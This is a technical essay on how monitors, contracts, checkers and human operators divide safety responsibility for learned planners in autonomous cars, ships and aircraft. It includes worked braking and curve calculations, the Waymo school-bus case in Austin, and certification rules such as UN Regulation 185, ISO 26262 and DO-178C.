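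Looking further ahead improved results up to four steps, but barely beyond that. With a one-step horizon, the proposed monitor completed 52% of missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times. In runs without faults, it wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The 2% figure is hard to explain and may be due to chance, since the published percentages are consistent with only six runs per horizon.

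The monitor triggered the fallback in all 30 runs where the mission failed. In 24 of them (22% of all runs), the vehicle also broke an immediate safety limit, even though the monitor was checking those limits. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback was too weak to recover, especially in dense traffic, and that future versions need better recovery and replanning.

Slowing down in dense traffic might also have caused some of the safety failures. The researchers don't give the number of safety failures for the other methods, so it's unclear from their results whether the monitor made the driving safer or more dangerous. Counting the safety failures in the same traffic with and without the fallback would answer this.

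## How responsibility is divided between planner, controller, monitor and people

A vehicle can still break a safety limit after its monitor correctly rejects a command. This happened in Tsai and Hariri's simulations when the fallback was too weak. The engineers must then decide whether to change the planner, the monitor or the fallback. The decision is easier if they have already agreed on what each part must do and what the other parts must provide to it.

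### A contract for the tracking controller

Engineers can record such an agreement as an assume-guarantee contract. It lists assumptions about a component's inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee about its output that holds while the assumptions are true. Suppose a car's tracking controller has this contract:

- Assumption: The planned trajectory always requires less than 3 m/s² of lateral (sideways) acceleration.
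- Guarantee: The car stays within 0.4 m of the planned path.

The planner's developers now know how much tracking error to allow for. If every planned path leaves 0.5 m between the side of the car and any parked vehicle, the real car will clear it by at least 0.1 m. They don't need to know how the controller works, and the controller's engineers don't need to know how the planner chose the path, which is useful when the planner is a neural network.

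Suppose the planner then orders a curve with a radius of 40 m at 12 m/s. The lateral acceleration is v²/r = 12²/40 = 3.6 m/s², so the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The car might still stay within 0.4 m, or it might run 0.6 m wide and scrape a parked van. Neither component has failed, because the planner ordered a curve that tyres can easily manage on a dry road, and the controller met its specification, which covers only gentler curves. To stay within the contract, the planner would have to reduce the speed to about 10.9 m/s (just under √(3 × 40)) or widen the curve to a radius of a little over 48 m.

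Engineers can get the 0.4 m figure by driving many curves on a test track and adding a margin to the largest error they measure. They can also calculate the largest possible error from a model of the car. The calculation covers every trajectory that meets the assumption, but its accuracy depends on the model's. Either way, the figure depends on tyre grip, crosswind and the weight in the car, so the contract needs assumptions about these too.

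The guarantee is also less useful if the planner keeps moving the path. Many planners produce a new trajectory several times a second. If each one starts from the car's measured position, the tracking error resets to zero with every plan, even if the car is drifting. A car that slides 0.1 m outwards before each new plan could be 1 m from the original path after ten plans, without ever being more than 0.1 m from the current one. Starting each plan from a point on the previous plan keeps the drift in the tracking error that the controller measures.

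*Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (Singh, Ahmadi Dastgerdi and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for a boat. The guidance system sends the autopilot a heading towards the next waypoint, and the autopilot removes the heading error within a time that the designers choose. The proof assumes that the waypoint is further away than the distance the boat covers in that time plus a small arrival radius. In the paper's example, the boat travels at 12 m/s, has one second to reach its heading and has an arrival radius of 0.31 m. The guarantee holds because the waypoint is 13.45 m away, which is more than the required 12.31 m. If a planner set a waypoint 10 m ahead, the guarantee would no longer apply, even if the autopilot worked correctly.

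A contract can also omit something important. In the same example, the boat has to turn at least 42° in one second, which at 12 m/s means an average lateral acceleration of nearly 9 m/s², enough to make most people standing on board fall. The contract limits the steering input, but with the example's values that limit would still allow turns of almost 590° per second.

### Who should reject the setpoint

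The planner is best placed to replace the 12 m/s setpoint for the curve, because it has information about the surrounding traffic and can slow the vehicle before the bend. Its developers should therefore build in the 3 m/s² limit. But if they do this only through a training penalty, a learned planner will sometimes exceed the limit, so a component downstream of the planner has to check its output.

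The controller's input is the natural place for the check, because the calculation needs only the speed and radius at each point of the trajectory, and the controller's engineers know the limit best. The check doesn't require judging traffic, so it also suits designs like the highway pilot, in which the tracking controller is not responsible for whether a trajectory is safe.

The controller should not repair the trajectory without reporting the change to the planner. If it slowed the car to 10.9 m/s, the car would take about 0.3 seconds longer to cover 40 m of the curve, which could be unsafe if the planner had timed the turn to fit a gap in oncoming traffic. If it kept the speed and steered less sharply, the car would run wide.

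When the controller rejects a trajectory, the car still needs one to follow. One solution is for the controller to accept only trajectories that end with the car stopped in a safe place. If it rejects a new trajectory, it continues along the last one it accepted and sends the planner the reason, so that the planner can generate another. If no acceptable trajectory arrives, the car stops at the end of the one it is following.

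The limit may also change during a trip. On a wet road, the controller might be able to keep the car within the 0.4 m tolerance only up to a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². Unless the planner receives the new limit, it will keep proposing curves that the controller rejects, and the car may stop at bends it could have taken safely at a lower speed.

### Units, reference frames and old commands

Limits on a setpoint may not work if the planner and controller interpret the numbers differently. For Have Leash, a hypothetical formation-flying test, Hobbs and colleagues list a scenario in which one component sends a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots. A command for 250 knots would then arrive as 422, and the aircraft would accelerate toward 422 knots. A check for implausible values might catch this. It would be less likely to catch the reverse error, which turns 250 knots into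 148, because that is a plausible landing approach speed.

The paper also mixes two conventions for measuring angles. Hobbs and colleagues define heading as the angle clockwise from north, but their formula for the wingman's target position uses the cosine for the east coordinate and the sine for the north one, which is correct for an angle anticlockwise from east. If the lead aircraft is flying north, the formula places the point that should be directly behind it to the west instead of the south. The error may exist only in the paper and not in any software, but it is easy to miss. A test on a heading of 45° would not reveal it, because both conventions give the same point behind the aircraft on that heading.

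Setpoints also go out of date. A car's waypoints are often relative to its position when the camera took the picture. At 12 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts every waypoint 2.4 m too far ahead unless the controller corrects for the car's movement. To do so, the controller needs a time stamp on each trajectory and a clock synchronized with the planner's.

The contract should also specify what happens if commands stop arriving. In the Have Leash requirements, the filter keeps using the network's last command, or maintains the current manoeuvre if it has never received a command. Hobbs and colleagues set no time limit on this. Repeating a command for a tenth of a second should do little harm, but a turn of 3° per second that continues for 10 seconds changes the aircraft's heading by 30°.

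*Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services in Distributed Intelligent Transportation* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) sets time limits for cars that can pass work such as trajectory planning to a nearby server to save energy. If a message takes too long or the gap between messages is too long, the car ends the remote service and restarts its own planner.

### Where Have Leash checks the starting position

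The Have Leash team debated whether the filter or the interface where the crew enter their settings should check, before each run, that the wingman is far enough from the airspace boundary and the lead aircraft. They chose the interface, so that the pilot gets the result before the settings go to the filter.

Hobbs and colleagues say little more about their reasons, but the advantage is that the safety pilot is still flying before the run begins and can move the aircraft to a better position. If the filter detected the problem after the network had taken over, it might have no safe command to send. The interface must also check for violations before the crew turn the filter back on mid-flight.

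The interface's check is valid only at the moment it runs. A wingman flying at 600 feet per second moves 1,200 feet if the crew take two seconds to activate the network. The filter therefore still has to alert the pilot when it can't find a safe command, as the team also requires.

### An untrusted planner and a trusted checker

The tracking contract does not cover whether the path itself is clear. The planner is responsible for that, but if it is a large neural network, its developers may be unable to prove that it reliably produces clear paths. They can instead split the requirement between the planner and a checker. The checker is responsible for rejecting any path that breaks a safety limit, and the planner only has to propose paths good enough to make rejections rare.

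ISO 26262 allows this kind of split, called decomposition. For a requirement rated ASIL D, the checker can carry the full D rating while the planner needs only ordinary quality management, provided the two are sufficiently independent. The strictest requirements then apply to the simpler component. But the checker can't drive the car, so whatever supplies the fallback path must be trustworthy too.

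A checker that shares the planner's sensors can miss the same dangers. Separate sensors would help, but not if the planner and checker teams both wrongly assumed that the vehicle could brake at 7 m/s² on a wet road. Developers can also make the checker less independent over time. If passengers complain about needless stops, developers may loosen the checker's limits until it accepts whatever the planner usually proposes.

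Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to be completely independent of the neural network, yet both receive the same position reports from the aircraft. The safety pilot provides an independent check by looking out of the window and comparing the view with the instruments. An uncrewed aircraft would need another source of information for this check.

In Dehler and colleagues' framework, the planner is untrusted because an attacker might have corrupted the server it runs on or the wireless link. The car compares each trajectory from the server with its own map, its own sensor detections and a grid of occupied space. The car always calculates its own steering and acceleration commands, whatever else the server does.

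The server can also supply the list of tracked objects, which is harder to check. The car matches the objects with its own detections and rejects the list if the average distance between them is too large. However, a list with one bad entry can still pass. If 19 objects are each within 0.2 m of a detection and a twentieth is 15 m from its match, the average is at most 0.94 m, which would pass a threshold of 1 m. A stricter threshold could make the car reject a correct list, because the server may use roadside sensors and report a pedestrian whom the car can't detect.

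The car can't easily determine whether an object is missing from the list, because a detection with no match might be noise. Dehler and colleagues look for missing objects indirectly, by checking whether the planned trajectory would hit anything the car's own sensors have detected. This works unless those sensors missed the object too.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Whether a path is safe also depends on other drivers, and a checker that guarded against everything they might do would never let the car move. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which develops automated driving systems, give the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which can do nothing to guarantee that nobody will hit it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant only to ensure that the car never causes an accident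 and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas that divide duties between road users.

One of these duties is to keep a safe following distance. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the rear car responds late:

1. During the response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at a. It covers vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of vᵣ + aρ.
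2. It then brakes at b, which takes a further (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b.
3. Meanwhile, the front car brakes at B and stops after v_f²/2B.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the initial speeds of the rear and front cars. If they start at the same speed and the rear car brakes more gently, the gap is smallest once both have stopped. The minimum safe distance is therefore the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

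d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.125 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 36.75 m to stop, and the safe distance falls to 22.0 m.

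While the gap is larger than d, the planner may do anything that stays within the assumed acceleration. When the gap shrinks to d, the car must brake at b or harder, and the calculation shows that it will then stop in time. The car doesn't need to predict what the driver in front will do, because the formula already assumes the hardest braking.

A checker can apply this rule to a learned planner without information about how the planner works. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes RSS as a contract on black-box vehicles and fits it into the Simplex architecture. The distance condition determines when to switch to the simple controller, which carries out the required response. The planner regains control once the condition holds with a margin.

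*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the model is safe and optimal in the direction of travel. It then translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, and compares the code's behaviour with a simulation.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving, combined with permission to drive assertively. The permission matters when a planner has to merge into heavy traffic. If it could never rely on other drivers to brake for it, it might wait at the end of the slip road indefinitely.

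### Objections to RSS

The following distance depends heavily on the chosen values. Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves it. With cars 4.5 m long at 20 m/s, a lane could carry about 1,600 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,700 at the shorter one, so companies have a reason to prefer the higher braking value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to settle the values together. That doesn't guarantee good values, but a regulator can at least see and dispute a figure of 6 m/s², whereas there may be no such figure if a neural network learned the distance from recordings.

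Even an agreed figure may be wrong for the road the car is on. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that varying and uncertain conditions make it hard for RSS to be both safe and permissive. Suppose a car keeps the 22.0 m distance, but a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s². If the car in front is on a drier patch and still brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 44 km/h. If the wet road reduces both cars' braking by a third, the impact speed is about 25 km/h. Always keeping a gap long enough for the worst road would prevent these collisions, but other drivers would keep moving into it.

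The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions, called micro-ODDs, each with its own values, so that the car can leave a longer gap only when conditions require it. The car still has to recognise which set it is in, so one that mistakes a wet road for a dry one would have the same collision.

RSS also depends on detecting the other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, and argue that they can validate the sensing with only about 100,000 hours of recordings. Their argument relies on sensing systems whose errors are independent. If two such systems each make a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without an error would establish the rate of one in 32,000 hours for each system. Shared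 causes such as fog would make joint errors more common.

A more basic objection is that a car can meet its RSS duties and still create a hazard. When the Zoox test car braked needlessly in Las Vegas in 2024 and a motorcyclist ran into it, the following-distance rule would have placed the duty on the motorcyclist, because it allows the vehicle in front to brake hard at any time, even without a reason. An STPA would still list the needless braking as an unsafe control action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid overly defensive driving that confuses other people, but the planner must meet that goal in addition to the distance rule. The objection therefore applies most strongly to developers who treat RSS as a complete definition of safe driving.

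A car can also keep a safe distance from everyone and still break traffic law, for example by passing a school bus with its stop arm out.

### Sharing the work with people

Many designs give some responsibilities to a driver, safety pilot or remote operator. Contracts for these people are harder to write because nobody can guarantee that a person will be paying attention. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, sets out the competencies that driving requires and uses STPA to analyse how drivers and automation share them. For an automatic lane-keeping system, the analysed commands include the target trajectory, the target speed and the transfer of control. Dividing the tasks this explicitly should help analysts notice any task that each side expects the other to do. Monkhouse also tried the method with engineers at the self-driving company Oxbotica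 and calls it a proof of concept that needs further testing.

People must also know which hazards the automation does not cover. The Have Leash filter does not protect the wingman from jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues therefore make the safety pilot responsible for that hazard and require the pilot to know that the filter does not cover it.

Unsafe actions by human operators of autonomous ships seem to be concentrated in handovers and emergencies, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covered 100 studies. Some remote operators follow the navigational information and decide for themselves whether to take over. Others stand by until the system signals that it needs help, and then have to work out what is happening from the beginning.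 A ship at 12 knots travels 370 m for each minute this takes.

### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's remote assistants also respond to requests for help from the software, but they provide information or advice and do not steer. One of the company's cars sent such a request in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB has published a preliminary account.

A school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed,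 but there was no crash.

The assistant could have prevented this by answering "Yes". The NTSB's account does not explain the mistake or describe what the assistant could see. The prompt may have contributed because it combines two questions. "No" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. The assistant may also have assumed the signals were off because the four cars had already driven past.

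Waymo's engineers could have prevented the car from driving on by making its software require stronger evidence to proceed than to stay stopped. They could have required a second human assistant to agree, for example, although two people looking at the same images might make the same mistake. The car had already stopped, and the software had enough evidence of a school bus to query the first assistant. That assistant's answer was only advice, so the software still made the decision to go.

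Waymo's managers could also have kept the car off the road at that hour. The school district had asked them to pause service during pickup and drop-off times, but they declined and relied on the software fixes instead. Those fixes would not necessarily help when a person told the car there was no school bus with active signals.

The bus driver had already put the stop arms out and could have done little more. The other motorists broke the same law, but none of them controlled the Waymo car. An analyst who left the remote assistant out of the STPA control structure would have missed the whole sequence. With the assistant included, the analyst could write the unsafe control action as "the assistant answers 'No' while the bus has active signals", then look for its causes in the images, the prompt and the assistant's training.

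When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision. He also said he was confident that the company was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, but a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encounters as well as the number it passes.

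The NTSB's 3 March account gives the sequence of events but not a probable cause. The investigation also covers other passes in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that it later expanded to include a pass on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

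A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet. In its recall query, NHTSA will look for the causes of the passes that happened after Waymo's fix, Claims Journal reports. The findings could show whether wrong answers from remote assistants were a common cause or whether the one on 12 January was an exception.

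## What certification requires of a planning component

No U.S. federal regulator had to approve the software release that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses in 2025. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through enforcement and defect investigations. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, made this point when the agency asked for comments on new international rules. In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a type of car before its maker can sell it. Airliners and large commercial ships need approval nearly everywhere.

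### Component, vehicle and organisation

An authority can approve a component, a whole vehicle, or the process by which a company keeps its products safe. Component approval suits a headlamp because a laboratory can measure the beam on a bench, and the result holds for any car the lamp fits. Component approval also suits some tracking controllers, such as ships' autopilots, because their job is the same whichever heading they receive. International standards describe tests for these autopilots (ISO 11674 for holding a heading and IEC 62065 for following a track).

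A planner's test results don't easily transfer from one vehicle to another. For example, a planner might command 50 km/h only when it has at least 22 m of clear road ahead. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops from that speed in about 21 m. A loaded van that brakes at 5.5 m/s² needs more than 24 m. The same planner could therefore drive the van into an obstacle, and testing the planner alone would not reveal this.

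Software approval also tends to rely on traceability, which means linking each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Linking code back to requirements is useful because code with no requirement may do something nobody asked for. With a learned planner, an assessor can link "slow down on wet roads" to training data and test results, but not to anything a person can read inside the planner.

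Whole-vehicle approval avoids this problem by judging what the vehicle does. But a few weeks of tests can't cover many situations, and the software will probably change soon afterwards, so authorities also audit how the company finds hazards, controls changes and investigates incidents. An audit can't replace evidence about the vehicle, because a company with excellent procedures can still release a bad planner.

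In an October 2026 paper, the UK government and its Vehicle Certification Agency asked whether authorities should be able to approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres and glazing. Separate approval could spare a supplier from repeating the assessment for every vehicle type, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues papers on UN vehicle rules. But the requirements are hard to split, the supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The UK paper suggests a flexible arrangement that keeps validation in the vehicle. Approval would still cover the whole driving system, of which the planner is only a part.

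### The UN regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two instruments with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for type approval, which other participating countries then recognise. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law and can work with either type approval or self-certification (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*, 2026).

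Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July, according to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026). Countries have six months from that date to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. The global regulation also needs national action. Each signatory is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

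The rules apply to SAE Level 3 and above, which includes cars that drive themselves on a motorway but may ask a person to take over. They cover perception, planning and control, but not the choice of destination or route. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

In its comments on the early-2026 draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, quotes two requirements that bear on setpoints. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the system "shall comply with traffic rules". A speed too high for a wet road could break the first, and a command to pass a school bus would break the second. Neither requirement mentions the planner, so the manufacturer has to work out what they mean for it and then show that the complete system meets them.

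Careful driving is hard to define for this purpose. Suppose an automated car travels at 50 km/h on a wet street and an obstacle comes into view 24 m ahead. With a half-second reaction and braking of 4.8 m/s², the car needs 27 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. A human driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and has slowed to 40 km/h needs about 30 m and hits it too. One who has slowed to 30 km/h needs less than 20 m and stops in time. Whether the automated car matches the human benchmark therefore depends on which speed the manufacturer considers careful.

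Proposed guidance leaves that choice largely to manufacturers. They should explain how they apply the comparison, but the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). WP.29 may adopt the full guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

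### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and an authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety. The draft's requirements include risk management and control of suppliers. Supplier control matters when a carmaker buys its planner from another company. An auditor could ask what happens when engineers change the prediction software. A good answer would include a step for finding every decision that uses the predictions, because the danger in Waymo's school-bus release arose in that part of the system.

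The manufacturer also writes a safety case for each driving feature. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The draft calls for a description of the system, an account of how it stays safe, claims supported by arguments and evidence, and an independent review. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

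The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Draft guidance from spring 2026 suggests judging test coverage by operating conditions, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because no single one is enough (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). An authority can run its own tests, including in simulation, and can choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. This lets it check situations the manufacturer did not prepare for.

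Simulations have to meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a change proposed two weeks before the June vote would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools can be used for and where its limits are. In the fog experiments by Ghalan and colleagues, the documented limits would include the formula that produced realistic images but made the network steer quite differently. The early-2026 draft also asked for the qualifications of individual people who work on the simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that an authority should judge the simulator's output instead. Comparing that output with track measurements would indeed reveal more than their qualifications.

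The draft guidance requires a root-cause analysis if the vehicle has a collision during testing. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must provide evidence before approval that it has dealt with the causes. With an end-to-end planner, developers may be able to reproduce the crash and retrain the network until it stops happening without learning why the network produced that path. Japan raised this difficulty in October 2026, along with the limited visibility into such systems' decisions and doubts about whether their behaviour can be reproduced. It proposed that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules.

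After approval, the manufacturer has to notify the authority of critical events promptly and report wider trends periodically. Vehicles also carry a data recorder. In the early-2026 draft, the thresholds for reporting an event included an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow. Waymo's school-bus violations would not have met either threshold, because none involved a collision, though the periodic reports might have covered them.

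The European Commission has since proposed tracking warning signs such as near misses. It tested two warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the recordings are of human drivers, and a learned planner may crash even with plenty of space ahead.

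### One speed setpoint through four standards

The UN rules let manufacturers decide how to build most of the safety argument. Carmakers use several voluntary standards for this, each covering a different way a setpoint can go wrong. The 50 km/h command on the wet street shows how these standards work together. A car following that command would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h, and it would have to travel at no more than 44 km/h to stop with 2 m to spare.

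ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that might change a setpoint from 44 to 50 km/h, or a broken connection that might stop the planner from receiving the rain signal. Engineers rate the resulting hazard and add protection to match the rating, such as error-checking memory and a backup for the signal.

If every part works and the planner still chooses 50 km/h, ISO 21448 applies. It requires developers to find the weakness in the function (the planner overestimates grip) and the condition that triggers it (rain combined with a short view). The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The wet street is an unknown hazardous scenario until analysis or testing reveals the problem. The developers then have to change the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also look for evidence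 that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to machine learning. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the data as well as the model and keep checking both throughout the system's life. For the wet street, they might require recordings from heavy and light rain, on worn and new asphalt, with correctly labelled speeds. They would keep some wet drives out of training to test the planner. These records partly replace the link between a requirement and a line of code, which a learned planner lacks. They show how the developers tried to teach the planner to slow down, but they do not show that it learned to do so.

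UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, concentrates on the safety case. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a design. It contains long lists of topics that the case must address, so that a team doesn't overlook one, such as remote operators. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that could prove a claim wrong. BSI's more recent guidance, *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, covers design, verification and the period after deployment for Level 3 and 4 cars.

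For the wet street, part of the safety case might look like this:

- Claim: In rain, the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance it can see is clear.
- The limit is right. STPA identified the unsafe command, and braking tests on a wet track supplied the 4.8 m/s² used to calculate 44 km/h.
- The planner usually obeys the limit. The training data contain enough wet roads, and the planner kept to the limit in 99.9% of test drives held back from training.
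- A monitor catches the rest. It lowers any setpoint above the limit, and engineers have verified its code.
- Hardware faults don't defeat the monitor. Fault-injection tests showed that it detects corrupted values.
- The claim stays true in service. The company counts how often a car exceeds the limit in rain.

An assessor can now look for the weakest point. If the planner and the monitor share a camera, both may mistake a thin film of water for dry asphalt. The count in the last line would miss the same cases because it uses the same estimate of grip. Comparing the commanded braking with the car's actual deceleration would be a more independent check.

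The violation count could still disprove part of the safety argument before anyone is hurt. If the company predicts one violation per 10,000 miles of wet driving and its fleet records twelve in the first 10,000 miles, the claim about the planner and monitor is almost certainly wrong.

### Ships under the IMO code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes it as goal-based. A ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and must also comply with the existing convention on safety at sea. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary.

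The code strongly emphasizes risk assessment, so in practice someone has to decide what counts as safe for a particular ship and route. The collision regulations require ships to pass at a "safe distance" without giving a number. For the two crossing ships, a minimum passing distance of 1 mile would rule out the 5° turn and require one of at least 28°, while a minimum of 0.3 miles, about the closest distance in the simulations by Patil and colleagues, would allow a turn of about 8°. The body that approves the ship therefore has to examine the chosen minimum as closely as the planner's record of meeting it.

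Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore, but that responsibility doesn't give the master the means to prevent a bad command. In the crossing example, a 40° turn has to begin within 4.6 minutes to leave a mile between the ships. If the remote centre receives an alarm after five minutes, it is too late for that turn to leave a mile, yet the master is still responsible. The risk assessment should therefore determine when the alarm must sound by working backwards from the last safe moment to act.

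The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code. Its safety committee was due to set up a working group for this in December 2026 and to develop the binding version in 2028. It expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, countries can try the code on their own ships, and the results may depend a good deal on how strict each country is.

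### Aircraft: hazards, levels and traceable code

Civil aviation has the most demanding software rules and the most difficulty with learned planners. Certification starts with a safety assessment under ARP4761A, a guideline from SAE International. Engineers list how each function could go wrong and rate how severe the effects would be. They then use methods such as fault trees to allocate safety requirements to the parts of the system, and later check that the finished design meets them. They also look for shared causes that could make two supposedly independent parts fail.

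If a planner commanded a large aircraft to pitch up when it was already flying slowly near the ground, and nothing detected the error, engineers would probably rate the failure catastrophic. The combination of faults that leads to it must be extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates for sensors and computers, but not for mistakes in software design, so software that could cause a catastrophe must instead meet Level A, the strictest of five assurance levels.

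DO-178C, the software standard, sets 71 objectives for Level A. Developers break high-level requirements down into detailed ones and trace those to the source code. They must also show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. For example, for the rule "if airspeed is low and thrust is not rising, refuse the pitch-up", the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least three tests.

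A neural network can pass this kind of coverage test even when the test has checked little of its behaviour. Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, but a short loop can calculate them all, with one decision about whether a number is negative. A single run would probably exercise both outcomes of that decision and score 100%, though it would have tried only one of about 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The code is correct and fully traceable, but the behaviour that needs checking is in the weights, and the standard was not written with those in mind.

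A trusted monitor around the planner helps less in an aircraft than in a car, where ISO 26262 can let the planner be developed under ordinary quality management. Under ARP4754B, the companion guideline on aircraft development, the monitor can take Level A, but the planner normally can't go below Level C if the two together guard against a catastrophe. Level C still requires developers to trace code to detailed requirements, so a learned planner faces the same obstacle there.

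Two efforts aim to provide an alternative. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a method it calls learning assurance, which replaces part of the traceability with evidence about data, training and how well the model performs on new inputs. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment until February 2026. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. Neither the proposal nor the standard was final at the end of 2025, and both may have advanced since.

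The proposed rules would allow some learned components to issue flight commands, but only within narrow limits. EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. A planner that imitates recorded pilots might qualify if a pilot on board can take over. The proposal would exclude the reinforcement-learning agents that Bowers and Thomas prepared for the XQ-58A, as well as any planner flying without human oversight. The first version of the joint standard was to focus on networks that developers train before installation and then freeze.

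An applicant who can't wait for these documents must agree on special conditions with the authority for each project. The X-62's AI flights took place under military test procedures, so they don't establish that a civil authority would accept a similar planner for carrying passengers.

### Retraining after approval

If developers retrain a planner to brake earlier on wet roads, they can't identify the affected lines of code and keep the existing approval for the rest of the planner.

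In countries that apply UN rules, a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires carmakers to have an audited process for software updates. The company checks whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, goes back to the authority. This check is manageable for a new map display but difficult for a planner, because a retrained network could in principle affect compliance with every driving requirement. The UN group has listed thresholds for system updates as future work.

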